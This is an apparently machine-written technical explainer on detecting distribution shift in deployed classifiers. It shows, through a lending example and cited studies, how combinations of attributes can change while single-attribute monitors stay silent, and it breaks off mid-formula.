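# Monitoring distribution shift across combinations of attributes: what it finds that single-attribute monitoring misses, and what it costs

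## What a shift monitor compares and what it is meant to catch

Distribution shift is a change in the data a machine-learning model receives after it goes into service, or in how those data relate to the outcomes the model predicts. The accuracy its developers measured holds only for data like the past examples the model learned from. Operators therefore often run a shift monitor alongside the model, a program that compares recent inputs with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a threshold. Most monitors compare one attribute of the inputs at a time, such as an applicant's age band, region or device.

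Suppose a lender uses a classifier to predict whether online loan applicants will repay or default. The lender records ten attributes per application, including income, age band, region and device. Most are inputs to the classifier. A few, such as the version of the application form, are metadata that the classifier does not use, but a monitor can track those too.

In consumer credit, the true label is whether the borrower repaid. It takes 12 to 36 months to emerge, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), and never emerges for applicants the lender turns down. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives delays of several days for much card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and up to years for clinical outcomes. Until the labels come in, the lender cannot compute an error rate, so it watches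 the applications and the classifier's predictions instead. Watching inputs may be useful even where labels arrive promptly. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* argues that performance figures alone will probably miss a change in the patient population unless the model does far worse on some classes than on others.

### Windows, distributions and two kinds of shift

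A monitor compares a reference window, which is data from a period that the operators accept as normal, with a current window of recent data. In an example from Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*, the manual for a commercial monitor, a run on 31 January uses the preceding seven days as the current window and 1 to 24 January as the reference window, so that no row falls in both. Microsoft also allows a fixed reference window, and it recommends using the training data as the reference for input comparisons.

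A rolling reference window moves along with slow change, so it may never differ much from the current window. With a fixed reference window, the differences from slow change can build up. On eleven years of loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, Solozobov found that ordinary change over time pushed the combined severity score of a fixed-reference monitor to its maximum in the later windows.

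Within a window, the marginal distribution of device is how often each device occurs across all applications, for example 60 percent phone and 40 percent computer. The joint distribution of region and device is how often each combination of the two occurs. Each combination, such as region = north and device = phone, is called a cell, so two regions and two devices make four cells. Different sets of cell frequencies can add up to the same marginals, which is why Alibi Detect's *Background*, the introduction to an open-source drift library, warns that testing each attribute separately may miss a change in the joint distribution.

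Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a lender that starts advertising on social media may get more applications from phones, while an applicant with given attributes is as likely to repay as before. Concept drift is a change in the relation itself, as when interest rates rise and applicants with the same attributes as last year's default more often.

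The term "concept drift" is used in more than one sense. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, complained that the field used its terms inconsistently, and they applied this one to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The lender's extra phone traffic would then count as concept drift. They call a change in the input-label relation "class drift". Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use "concept drift" in the narrow sense, for a change in that relation only, and add the condition that the distribution of inputs stays the same. The narrow sense, without that condition, is more useful for monitoring because it identifies the changes that a monitor cannot detect without labels. Real events often change both the inputs and their relation to the labels.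 A recession, for example, changes both who applies and who repays.

### Single-attribute monitoring, step by step

Suppose the lender compares 1,000 applications from a normal month with 1,000 from last week. For each of the ten attributes, the monitor calculates one number that summarises the difference between the two sets and checks it against a threshold. Three such summaries are widely used.

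For a numeric attribute such as income, the monitor can rank the values and compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) is the fraction of the reference window at or below the value x, and G(x) is the same fraction for the current window. If 42 percent of reference applicants and 50 percent of current ones earn at most 30,000 a year, and the gap is narrower at every other income, then D = 0.08. A statistical test converts this into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both windows came from the same distribution, which here is about 0.003. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the guide to another monitoring library, notes that the statistic is more sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution than in the tails. It could therefore miss a handful of implausibly high incomes.

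For a categorical attribute such as device, the monitor counts rows per value and computes the chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the observed count for one value in one window, and E is the count expected if both windows had the same distribution. Suppose phones rise from 600 to 650 of the 1,000 applications in each window. The pooled share of phones is 62.5 percent, so the expected counts in each window are 625 phones and 375 computers. Every observed count differs from its expected count by 25, which gives a χ² of 5.33 and a p-value of about 0.02.

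Credit-risk teams more often use the population stability index (PSI), which works on categories or on binned numbers (ten bins that each hold a tenth of the reference window, for example):

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

Here p is the share of the reference window in a bin and q the share of the current window. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index to a 1994 credit-scoring textbook by Edward Lewis. Industry still uses his cut-offs as a rule: a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 is a reason to consider rebuilding the model. For the device counts, PSI = 0.05 · ln(0.65/0.60) − 0.05 · ln(0.35/0.40), or about 0.011, roughly a tenth of the first cut-off.

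On the same counts, then, the chi-square test raises an alarm at the customary 0.05 level, while PSI, at 0.011, is far below its threshold of 0.10. For a shift of a given size, the p-value falls as the windows grow. With 100,000 applications in each window, the same five-point rise gives χ² = 533, but PSI is still 0.011. The phone share would have to climb to about 75 percent for PSI to reach 0.10, however many applications the lender had. The defaults in Evidently AI's open-source monitoring library account for this difference by using significance tests at 0.05 for up to 1,000 reference rows and distance measures with a threshold of 0.1 for larger reference sets.

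### Power and false alarms

A false alarm is an alarm raised when both windows come from the same distribution. If the lender tests each attribute at the 0.05 significance level, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Across ten independent attributes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, each time the monitor runs.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests. With K attributes, the monitor raises an alarm only if some p-value falls below α/K, which for the lender is 0.05/10 = 0.005. Each of the ten tests then has at most a 0.005 chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 0.05, whether or not the attributes depend on each other. In the example, the income shift (p = 0.003) still triggers an alarm, but the device shift (p = 0.02) no longer does.

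A stricter threshold reduces the test's power, which is the probability that it raises an alarm when a shift of a given size is present. Suppose the phone share has risen from 60 to 65 percent. With 1,000 rows in each window, the chi-square test detects the change about 64 percent of the time at the 0.05 level and about 31 percent of the time at 0.005. Doubling both windows raises the detection rate at 0.005 to about 68 percent, but if applications arrive at a steady pace, the lender waits twice as long for a full window.

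The correction is also stricter than necessary when attributes move together, as income and requested amount do. The actual false-alarm rate can then be as low as 1/K of the intended rate, according to Alibi Detect. False discovery rate control is a looser alternative that allows some expected fraction of the flagged attributes to be false alarms. Neither method, applied within a single run, corrects for repeated runs, so a weekly monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per run will still produce two or three false alarms a year.

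PSI has no built-in false-alarm rate. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observed that banks apply the cut-offs without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed shifts. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms at a PSI threshold of 0.2. The test drew 30 daily batches at random from the reference data itself, a census table with 14 attributes, so every alarm was false. Batches of 50 rows set off an alarm on all 30 days, and batches of 100 rows did so on 29. Batches of 200 rows set off an alarm on an average of 1.6 days, and batches of 300 or more rows set off none.

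With no shift, the population stability index (PSI) over B bins averages about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for windows of n and m rows. With ten bins, 50 current rows and a very large reference window, that average is 0.18, so noise alone nearly reaches the threshold. Potgieter and colleagues describe the same weakness in loan portfolios of under 100 borrowers, where one borrower changing category can push the index over a cut-off. They see the opposite problem in portfolios of more than a million, where large numbers of borrowers change category while the index stays below the cut-off.

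### Shift, alarm and failure

A change in the input distribution, an alarm from the monitor, and a drop in the classifier's performance are separate events, and each can happen without the other two. An alarm alone therefore does not prove that the classifier has failed.

The lender's extra phone traffic may be harmless. If the classifier is equally accurate on phone and computer applications, its error rate won't change, and under the corrected threshold the monitor probably won't raise an alarm either. Even a shift that does trigger the alarm can be harmless. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) divided photographs of 100 objects by camera angle and treated one half-turn as reference data and the other as new data. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. In one census-income benchmark in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), accuracy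 was 9.5 points higher after the shift. Both are benchmark results, but Solozobov cites a similar finding by Eck and colleagues from deployed supply-chain models. Every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test they ran was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered operationally.

Singh's 50-row batches are a clear example of an alarm without a shift. Monitors that track errors instead of inputs can also raise false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) ran DDM, an older detector that tracks a classifier's errors as labels arrive, on data streams with no change in them. At default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80 percent of the runs.

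The most worrying case for the lender is a model that fails while the monitor detects no shift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) altered how one input drives the label in generated data. Precision, the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-values stayed well above 0.05, and a second distance measure gave only sporadic alerts, which were just as common in the undrifted data. Solozobov similarly changed the labels in the Lending Club loans and left the inputs alone. None of his label-free measures changed at all, which was inevitable because they don't use labels. Neither experiment shows how often real credit models meet concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

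The events are not completely independent. If the classifier and the joint distribution of inputs and labels both stay the same, the expected error rate cannot change. When the expected error rate does change, at least one of them must have changed, but an input monitor may not be able to detect that change.

"Got worse" needs its own threshold, because measured accuracy fluctuates too. Dolin and colleagues propose two separate tests for clinical models, one for whether the data changed and one for whether performance fell by more than a user-set tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise calls a shift "harmful" only if it degrades performance excessively, and treats the alarm as the outcome of a test for such shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* bases the tolerance on sampling noise, so with 1,280 labelled rows, a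 drop of less than about 4.8 points counts as benign. *What Changed?* argues that retraining is the right response when the relation of inputs to labels has changed, but that it wastes effort and sometimes does harm when only the inputs have changed.

### Why monitors work one column at a time

Single-attribute monitoring is popular despite these limits partly because it takes little computation. Ten attributes need ten comparisons, and each takes little more than a pass over one column. Even so, Microsoft suggests that operators of models with many features monitor only a subset, to save computation and reduce noise, and that people who know the model set the thresholds, to avoid alert fatigue.

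The results are also easy to read and act on. If a form update starts sending income in thousands, the alert is on the income column, two histograms show the problem, and an engineer knows which field to repair. DataRobot, a commercial platform, plots each feature's PSI against its importance to the model, which makes a large shift in an influential column easy to spot. Evidently AI also tests each column separately, and by default it reports drift for the whole dataset when at least half the columns have drifted. One broken income field would therefore show up in the column report but would not by itself signal dataset drift.

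Separate tests have also performed well in comparisons. On unreduced images with 1,000 new samples, Rabanser and colleagues recorded a detection rate of 0.54 for pixel-by-pixel tests with a Bonferroni correction and 0.55 for a test on all pixels at once, a result that surprised them. But most of the shifts they simulated, such as added noise, rotation and the removal of a class, change the distributions of individual pixels, which separate tests can detect.

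## How combinations can change while every attribute looks the same

Separate tests fail when each attribute keeps its own distribution and only the way the attributes occur together changes. Two yes/no attributes are enough to show this. Suppose half of the lender's applicants live in the north and half apply by phone. In the reference window the two attributes are unrelated, so each of the four cells holds 25 percent of the applications. In the current window the cells look different:

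| Cell | Reference | Current | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| north, phone | 25% | 40% | +15 |
| north, computer | 25% | 10% | −15 |
| south, phone | 25% | 10% | −15 |
| south, computer | 25% | 40% | +15 |

The north still supplies 40 + 10 = 50 percent of the applications, and phones still account for 40 + 10 = 50 percent. PSI is therefore zero for both attributes. Yet the phone share has risen from 50 to 80 percent among northern applicants and fallen from 50 to 20 percent among southern ones.

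Total variation distance measures the size of this change. It is half the sum of the absolute differences over all cells, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cell in common. Here it is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30, so at least 30 percent of the applications would have to move to another cell to turn one distribution into the other.

The single-attribute tests would miss the change even with larger windows, because the differences they measure are zero. A chi-square test on the four cells detects the change. With 1,000 applications in each window, χ² is 198, and any value above 7.8 is significant at the 0.05 level.

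A two-by-two table can change in only one way while both marginals stay fixed. If one cell gains d, the other cell in its row and the other cell in its column must each lose d, and the opposite cell must gain d. The total variation distance between the old and new tables is then 2d.

The shift can also happen in reverse, from 40, 10, 10 and 40 percent back to 25 percent each. A faulty database join that attached each device value to a random application would have this effect. The column would contain the same values, so the device counts would not change, but device would no longer have any relation to region. Shuffling one column preserves every marginal distribution exactly, whatever its shape. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) uses this kind of shuffling to simulate attacks on sensor networks. In its scenario, an attacker who controls one sensor replays that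 sensor's readings from an earlier day. The readings have the right marginal distribution but no longer match those of related sensors.

### A correlation that changes sign

Numeric attributes can change in the same way. *Multivariate Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for the open-source monitoring library NannyML, constructs a dataset with three features and one row every five minutes for 20 weeks. The first two features share a random signal, and each adds its own noise with a standard deviation one-eighth that of the signal, so their correlation is about +0.98. For the last five weeks, the code rotates the data by 90 degrees, which turns each pair of values (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁) and changes the correlation to about −0.98.

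Each feature follows the same bell curve centred on zero, which looks the same when the sign is flipped, so Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the individual features showed no drift.

The rotation works only because of that symmetry. Rotating the lender's data on income and requested amount would produce negative incomes, which a check on the income column would catch. But a correlation can change sign without a rotation. If the highest-income applicants used to request the largest loans and now request the smallest, both columns can contain the same values as before.

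NannyML filled in the labels and predictions at random, so the dataset can't be used to measure the effect on a classifier. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives a three-row example in which the predictions do change. Features x, y and z each take the values 1, 2 and 3 in both samples, and the model computes xz + y + z. In the reference sample, the features rise together, and the predictions are 3, 8 and 15. In the new sample, the same values are combined differently, and the predictions are 9, 8 and 6.

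The average prediction falls from 8.7 to 7.7, entirely because of the product xz, since the averages of y and z do not depend on how the values combine. A lender that tracks the distribution of its classifier's predictions may therefore notice some marginal-preserving shifts, but it would miss the shift in region and device if the classifier used only one of them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes tracking Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features, to detect changes in how features depend on each other. It also warns that direct tests for such changes are sensitive and can raise false alarms.

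### Why a joint comparison contains every marginal change

Adding attributes to a comparison never lowers the total variation distance. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, prove this in an appendix. For region and device, the proof has three steps:

1. The northern share of applications is the sum of the north-phone and north-computer cells. The change in the northern share is therefore the sum of the changes in those two cells.
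2. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. In the example, the changes of +15 and −15 points add up to 0, while their absolute values add up to 30.
3. The same holds for the south. Adding the two regions and halving gives the distance for region alone on one side, and the distance for region and device together on the other.

Write P for the reference distribution, Q for the current one, r for region and d for device. Then:

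½ Σᵣ |P(r) − Q(r)| = ½ Σᵣ |Σ_d (P(r,d) − Q(r,d))| ≤ ½ Σᵣ Σ_d |P(r,d) − Q(r,d)|

The argument also holds when r stands for any set of attributes and d for any attributes added to it. The distance over all ten of the lender's attributes is therefore at least as large as the distance over any pair, which is at least as large as the distance for either member of the pair. The distance for region alone equals the distance for region and device together only if, within each region, no device gains share while another loses it. Otherwise, some of the change cancels when the monitor adds up the cells, and the marginal distribution changes less than the joint distribution.

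The joint distance can be larger than the marginal distances even when the relation between the attributes has not changed. Suppose region and device are independent in both windows, and the northern share and the phone share each rise from 50 to 80 percent. Each marginal distance is 0.30, and the joint distance is 0.39. Single-attribute monitoring alone would catch this shift.

The proof also concerns the true distributions, but a monitor has only samples. Webb and colleagues warn that small differences and estimation errors accumulate as attributes are added, so the measured distance moves towards 1 and becomes less informative. Ten yes/no attributes make 1,024 cells. If those cells are equally likely and each window holds 1,000 applications, the measured distance averages about 0.5 even with no shift. For a single yes/no attribute with a 50 percent share, the average is only about 0.02.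 So although a joint comparison includes every change in a single attribute's distribution, a test based on it can have less power to detect that change than a test on that attribute alone.

A single distance for all ten attributes also doesn't show where the change is. In *Computing Marginal and Conditional Divergences between Decomposable Models with Applications*, Lee, Webb and colleagues (2023) think a small proportion of the variables probably accounts for most of the difference between two high-dimensional distributions. They developed a way to calculate the difference over any chosen subset of variables, because looking at variables one at a time would miss changes in the relations between them.

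### How much the marginals can hide

Fixed marginals put a limit on what can change unseen. Let p be the share of applicants in the north, q the share who use a phone, and r the share of the north-phone cell. That cell cannot be larger than either p or q. The share of applicants who are neither northern nor on a phone is 1 − p − q + r, and it cannot be negative, so r is at least p + q − 1. Together these give:

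max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(p, q)

The width of this range is the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, so the rarest of the four attribute values determines how far a cell can move without changing either marginal. The total variation distance is at most twice that width.

| North (p) | Phone (q) | Possible range of the north-phone cell | Largest hidden change in a cell | Largest hidden distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
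| 50% | 50% | 0 to 50% | 50 points | 1.00 |
| 30% | 60% | 0 to 30% | 30 points | 0.60 |
| 90% | 90% | 80 to 90% | 10 points | 0.20 |
| 2% | 50% | 0 to 2% | 2 points | 0.04 |

A cell's share changes by these maximum amounts only if it moves from one end of its range to the other. In the first row, all northern applicants would use phones and all southern applicants would use computers in one window, and the reverse would be true in the other. If every cell starts at 25 percent, none can gain or lose more than 25 points.

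The last row applies to any rare attribute, such as an outdated application form that 2 percent of applicants still use. As long as that share stays the same, no cell that includes the old form can gain or lose more than 2 percentage points, even if the form's users change in other ways.

That limits how much the lender's applications can change as a whole, but the 2 percent on the old form can still change completely. If everyone with the old form switched from phones to computers, and enough other applicants switched the other way to keep the phone share at 50 percent, the distance over the whole table would be only 0.04. Whether such a change matters depends on how the classifier handles the affected cells.

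### Pairs have the same blind spot

Comparing every pair of attributes would catch the shift in region and device, but a change among three attributes can escape it. Take three yes/no attributes: north, phone and under 40. In the reference window all eight cells hold 12.5 percent. In the current window only the cells with an even number of "yes" values remain, at 25 percent each:

| North | Phone | Under 40 | Current share |
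|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 25% |
| yes | yes | no | 25% |
| yes | no | yes | 25% |
| no | yes | yes | 25% |

Each attribute is "yes" in two of the four rows, so all three shares are still 50 percent. For any two columns, each of the four combinations appears exactly once, so every pairwise cell is still at 25 percent and a comparison of pairs would find no difference. But half of the original cells are now empty, and the total variation distance over all three attributes is 0.5. Any two attributes determine the third. For example, every northern applicant on a phone is 40 or older.

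The construction works for any number of attributes. With ten attributes, keeping only the cells with an even number of "yes" values leaves the distribution of every set of nine unchanged.

A joint distribution over ten yes/no attributes has 1,023 free numbers, because the shares of its 1,024 cells must add up to 100 percent. If the ten single-attribute shares stay fixed, 1,013 numbers can still change: 45 for pairs and 968 for combinations of three or more attributes. This count does not measure how often those combinations change in practice. A shift escapes a comparison of pairs completely only if gains and losses cancel in all the pairs at once, which is a stricter condition than cancelling in the single attributes.

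### How often real shifts leave the marginals unchanged

Shuffled columns and replayed data can leave every marginal exactly the same, but most real causes are unlikely to. In practice, a more likely problem is that the marginals change too little to raise an alarm.

Suppose 10 percent of the lender's applicants are under 25, 20 percent live on the coast, and the two attributes are independent, so 2 percent are both. An advertising campaign then triples the number of young coastal applicants without changing the number of other applicants. Between a reference window and a current window of 1,000 applications each, the number of young coastal applicants rises from 20 to 58, the number of under-25s from 100 to 135, and the number of coastal applicants from 200 to 231.

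The p-values for these two attributes are about 0.015 and 0.09, both above 0.005, the corrected threshold for ten attributes. PSI is about 0.01 for each. A chi-square test on the four cells gives a p-value below 0.001, which is low enough to raise an alarm even after a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs.

Webb and colleagues compared joint and marginal changes in three real datasets, though their results don't show how often hidden shifts occur. They divided each numeric attribute into five bins and measured change with total variation distance. One dataset covers electricity prices, demand and transfers in the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria from May 1996 to December 1998. For each day in it, they compared the previous 30 days with the next 30.

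The distance jumped around 2 May 1997, when a trial market opened for wholesale electricity trading between the states. Until then, the Victorian price, Victorian demand and the transfers between the states had been constant in the data. A constant column adds nothing to a joint distance, so the distance for the two prices together was the same as for the New South Wales price alone. After that date all three columns began to vary, so a monitor on the Victorian price alone would have caught the change. Webb, Lee and colleagues say in *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, the journal version of the study, that a drift detector should have no difficulty with the spikes in this dataset. They intended their method to describe where a change lies.

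The satellite data are a closer example of a hidden change. Webb and colleagues compared images of French farmland from 5 May and 29 November 2013, using seven light bands and three indices. The distance between the two dates over all ten attributes was 0.68. The vegetation and water indices each changed relatively little on their own, but the distances were high when either was combined with most other attributes.

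Even so, the two indices changed. In the journal version, the colour scale for single attributes and pairs runs from about 0.2 to 0.5. PSI is at least four times the square of the total variation distance over the same bins, so a distance of 0.2 means a PSI of at least 0.16, above the usual cut-off for an investigation. The higher values for pairs also do not show that the relation between the attributes changed, because a pair's distance can exceed both single distances even when the attributes are independent.

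A breakdown by crop gives better evidence that the combination matters. Both indices changed substantially on wheat and rapeseed fields, where the crops were at their peak in May and gone by November, but not on maize fields, which were bare soil on both dates. Land use had a distance of exactly zero between the dates, but only because the dataset assigns each point one land use for the whole year. The researchers also chose the two dates because they expected large seasonal changes between them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often a hidden shift would occur from one month to the next in deployment.

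Constructed shifts cannot show how often this happens in practice. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested five families of artificial data streams with concept drift and an unchanged input distribution. Single-attribute tests missed every shift in four families. They detected shifts in the fifth only because a flaw in the generator altered the column that held the labels. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests that included the label as an extra column still missed two families. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to the tests' inability to detect changes in dependence, compounded by the strict Bonferroni correction.

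The dependence in those streams is between inputs and labels, so the experiment does not show how often relations among the inputs change. The team also used 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. This shift was also artificial, since they added a synthetic label that changed over time and left every row's features unchanged.

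## When a changed combination makes the classifier worse

The shift in region and device matters to the lender only if the classifier makes more mistakes because of it. Overall error is an average over the cells, in which each cell counts according to its share of the applications:

overall error = Σ (cell share × cell error)

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30 percent of northern phone applications and on 5 percent of those in each of the other three cells. In the reference window, each cell contains 25 percent of applications, so the overall error rate is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 5 = 11.25 percent. In the current window, the north-phone cell contains 40 percent, so the overall error rate is 0.40 × 30 + 0.60 × 5 = 15 percent. The overall error rate is a third higher, although the error rate in every cell and the marginal distributions of region and device are unchanged.

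The size of the increase follows from the fixed marginals, which force the four cells to change by +d, −d, −d and +d. Multiplying each change by the error rate e of its cell and adding the results gives:

change in overall error = d × (e[north, phone] − e[north, computer] − e[south, phone] + e[south, computer])

The part in brackets is the interaction contrast, which measures how much the effect of device on the error rate differs between the regions. In the example, applying by phone raises the error rate by 25 points in the north and makes no difference in the south, so the contrast is 30 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 25 points. Multiplying this by d, which is 0.15, gives the increase of 3.75 points.

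A hidden shift can also make the classifier look better. If the north-phone cell shrank from 25 to 10 percent, overall error would fall to 7.5 percent. The chi-square test on the four cells gives the same value, 198, whether the cell shrinks to 10 percent or grows to 40, so the lender can't tell from the alarm alone whether errors have gone up or down.

### When the same shift leaves average error unchanged

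Now suppose the effects of region and application method on the error rate add together. The base error rate is 5 percent, living in the north adds 10 percentage points, and applying by phone adds 6 points in either region.

| Cell | Reference share | Current share | Interacting errors | Additive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north, phone | 25% | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| north, computer | 25% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
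| south, phone | 25% | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| south, computer | 25% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Overall error, reference | | | 11.25% | 13% |
| Overall error, current | | | 15% | 13% |

When errors are additive, the interaction contrast is 21 − 15 − 11 + 5 = 0, and the shift leaves overall error at 13 percent. The same holds for any number of attributes. If each attribute contributes separately to the error rate, the average contribution of device depends only on how many applicants use each device. A hidden input shift therefore changes average error only where attributes interact in their effect on the classifier's error rate.

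A shift that also leaves every pairwise distribution unchanged can change the classifier's overall error only if its error rate depends on an interaction among at least three attributes. In the earlier example of north, phone and under 40, only the cells with an even number of "yes" values remain after the shift. If the classifier is wrong on 30 percent of young northern phone applicants and 5 percent of everyone else, its overall error falls from about 8.1 to 5 percent, because there are no longer any young northern phone applicants. If the cells with an odd number of "yes" values had remained, error would have risen to 11.25 percent.

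The average error rate can stay the same while the rates for particular groups change. In the additive example, the error rate among northern applicants rises from 18 to 19.8 percent, because more of them now use phones, and the rate among southern applicants falls from 8 to 6.2 percent. If a group is rare, its error rate can rise sharply with little effect on the average. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30 percent of phone applications that use the outdated form, and on 5 percent of all others. If the 2 percent of applicants on that form all switched from computers to phones, their error rate would rise from 5 to 30 percent, but the overall rate would rise by only half a point.

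These calculations assume that the error rate within each cell stays fixed. But applications in the north-phone cell still differ in income, age and the other attributes the lender records. If northern phone applicants become poorer on average, the error rate in their cell may change even if applicants with the same attributes repay as often as before.

The lender can estimate the interaction contrast from older applications whose labels have arrived. With 250 labelled applications in each cell, the standard error of the estimate is about 4 points. A contrast of 25 points would stand out, but one of 5 points could easily be noise.

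### Why errors interact

A classifier's errors can depend on combinations of features even if the classifier only adds up its features. The three-row example by Shanbhag and colleagues, in which x, y and z keep their values and only the combinations change, helps explain why. The last column below adds a simpler model for comparison.

| Sample | x | y | z | xz + y + z | x + y + z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
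| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Reference | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| New | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| New | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| New | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The simpler model's average prediction is 6 in both samples, but its individual predictions change from 3, 6 and 9 to 6, 6 and 6. A lender that approved every score of 8 or more would approve one of the three reference applicants and none of the new ones. Whether a decision is wrong depends on which side of the cut-off the score falls, so a small extra contribution from one feature may matter only when another feature has already brought the score close to the cut-off.

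The table contains no true outcomes, so it does not show whether either model got worse. If the true outcomes follow xz + y + z, the original model is exactly right in both samples, even though its predictions have changed.

Large interactions have occurred in commercial products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs that classified faces as male or female. IBM's program was wrong on 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, 12.0 percent of darker-skinned men, 7.1 percent of lighter-skinned women and 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. The interaction contrast is 34.7 − 12.0 − 7.1 + 0.3 = 15.9 points. If the share of darker-skinned women among the faces rose by 10 points, with the overall shares of women and of darker-skinned people unchanged, the program's error rate would rise by about 1.6 points. The study tested the program as it was at one point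 in time, so it does not show how often such a shift occurred among the program's users.

### Three routes to failure

A changed combination can lead to more errors in three ways:

- A cell where the classifier is weak becomes more common, as with the lender's northern phone applications.
- The relation between inputs and labels changes inside a cell. A large northern employer might close, for example, and phone applicants who worked there might start to default.
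- Applications arrive with a combination that the training data never contained.

A monitor that compares combinations of inputs can detect when a combination becomes more common or appears for the first time, but the lender still needs labels to detect a change in who repays.

Several of these changes can happen at once. Suppose the north-phone cell grows from 25 to 40 percent and the employer's closure also raises its error rate from 30 to 40 percent. Overall error then rises by 7.75 points, from 11.25 to 19 percent. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a common way to divide such an increase into two parts. Here, the change in shares at the old error rates adds 3.75 points, and the change in error rates at the new shares adds 0.40 × 10 = 4 points. A domain expert sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in performance worth finding, and the method then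 searches for subgroups with a large drop.

This two-part calculation needs an old error rate for every cell in the current window, and a combination that never occurred before has none. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem by comparing old and new errors only on inputs that both datasets contain. They define a shared distribution s that gives more weight to inputs that are common in both:

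s ∝ p · q / (p + q)

Here p is the share of a cell in the old data and q its share in the new data. If either share is zero, so is s. In the lender's case, the two cells that grew each have a shared weight of about 34 percent, and the two that shrank each have about 16 percent. The increase of 7.75 points then divides into three parts:

| Part of the increase | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
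| Harder inputs that are common in both datasets | Move from old shares to shared weights, with old errors | 2.29 |
| Changed relation of inputs to labels | Move from old to new errors, with shared weights | 3.41 |
| Inputs that were rare or absent in the old data | Move from shared weights to new shares, with new errors | 2.05 |

The parts correspond only loosely to the three routes. No cell in the example is new, but the last part accounts for about 2 points because the north-phone cell is more common in the current window than in the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

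With many attributes, the lender could not count every cell. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use its output to estimate the weights. They also need some labels from the new data, though fewer than training a new model would require.

A model that predicts whether people have jobs illustrates the method. It was trained on census data from West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70 percent there and 61 percent in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment was hard to predict in West Virginia, reweighting the old training data may help. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the developers may need new labels or additional features. If the errors come from people who were rare or absent in the West Virginia data, a survey of those groups would be more useful.

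### Combinations that training never contained

A combination can be new to a classifier even if each of its parts is familiar. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorted photographs into 12,868 sets by the object pictured and its surroundings, such as cats with sinks. One experiment trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs and tested them on 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. All the training photographs of cats came from sets with sofas or beds. The experiment varied the surroundings of the dogs in training, using a distance score based on how much the sets overlap.

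With ordinary training, the classifier was 84 percent accurate when the dogs' surroundings in training were closest to those in the test photographs. As the distance grew, accuracy fell to about 60, 36 and finally 24 percent. Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The classifier had probably learned to associate indoor furniture with cats, so it mistook most of the dogs for cats. Four training methods meant to make classifiers more robust scored between 26 and 34 percent at the greatest distance. Accuracy also fell with distance in the three other tasks. For example, it fell from 89 to 28 percent for bowls and cups, but only from 96 to 73 percent for elephants and horses.

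A monitor can look for new combinations without estimating how common each one is. Software testers already measure how many combinations of settings their tests include, because some faults appear only when particular settings occur together. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, adapted this idea to compare two datasets. The resulting measure is set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC), which Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define as:

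SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

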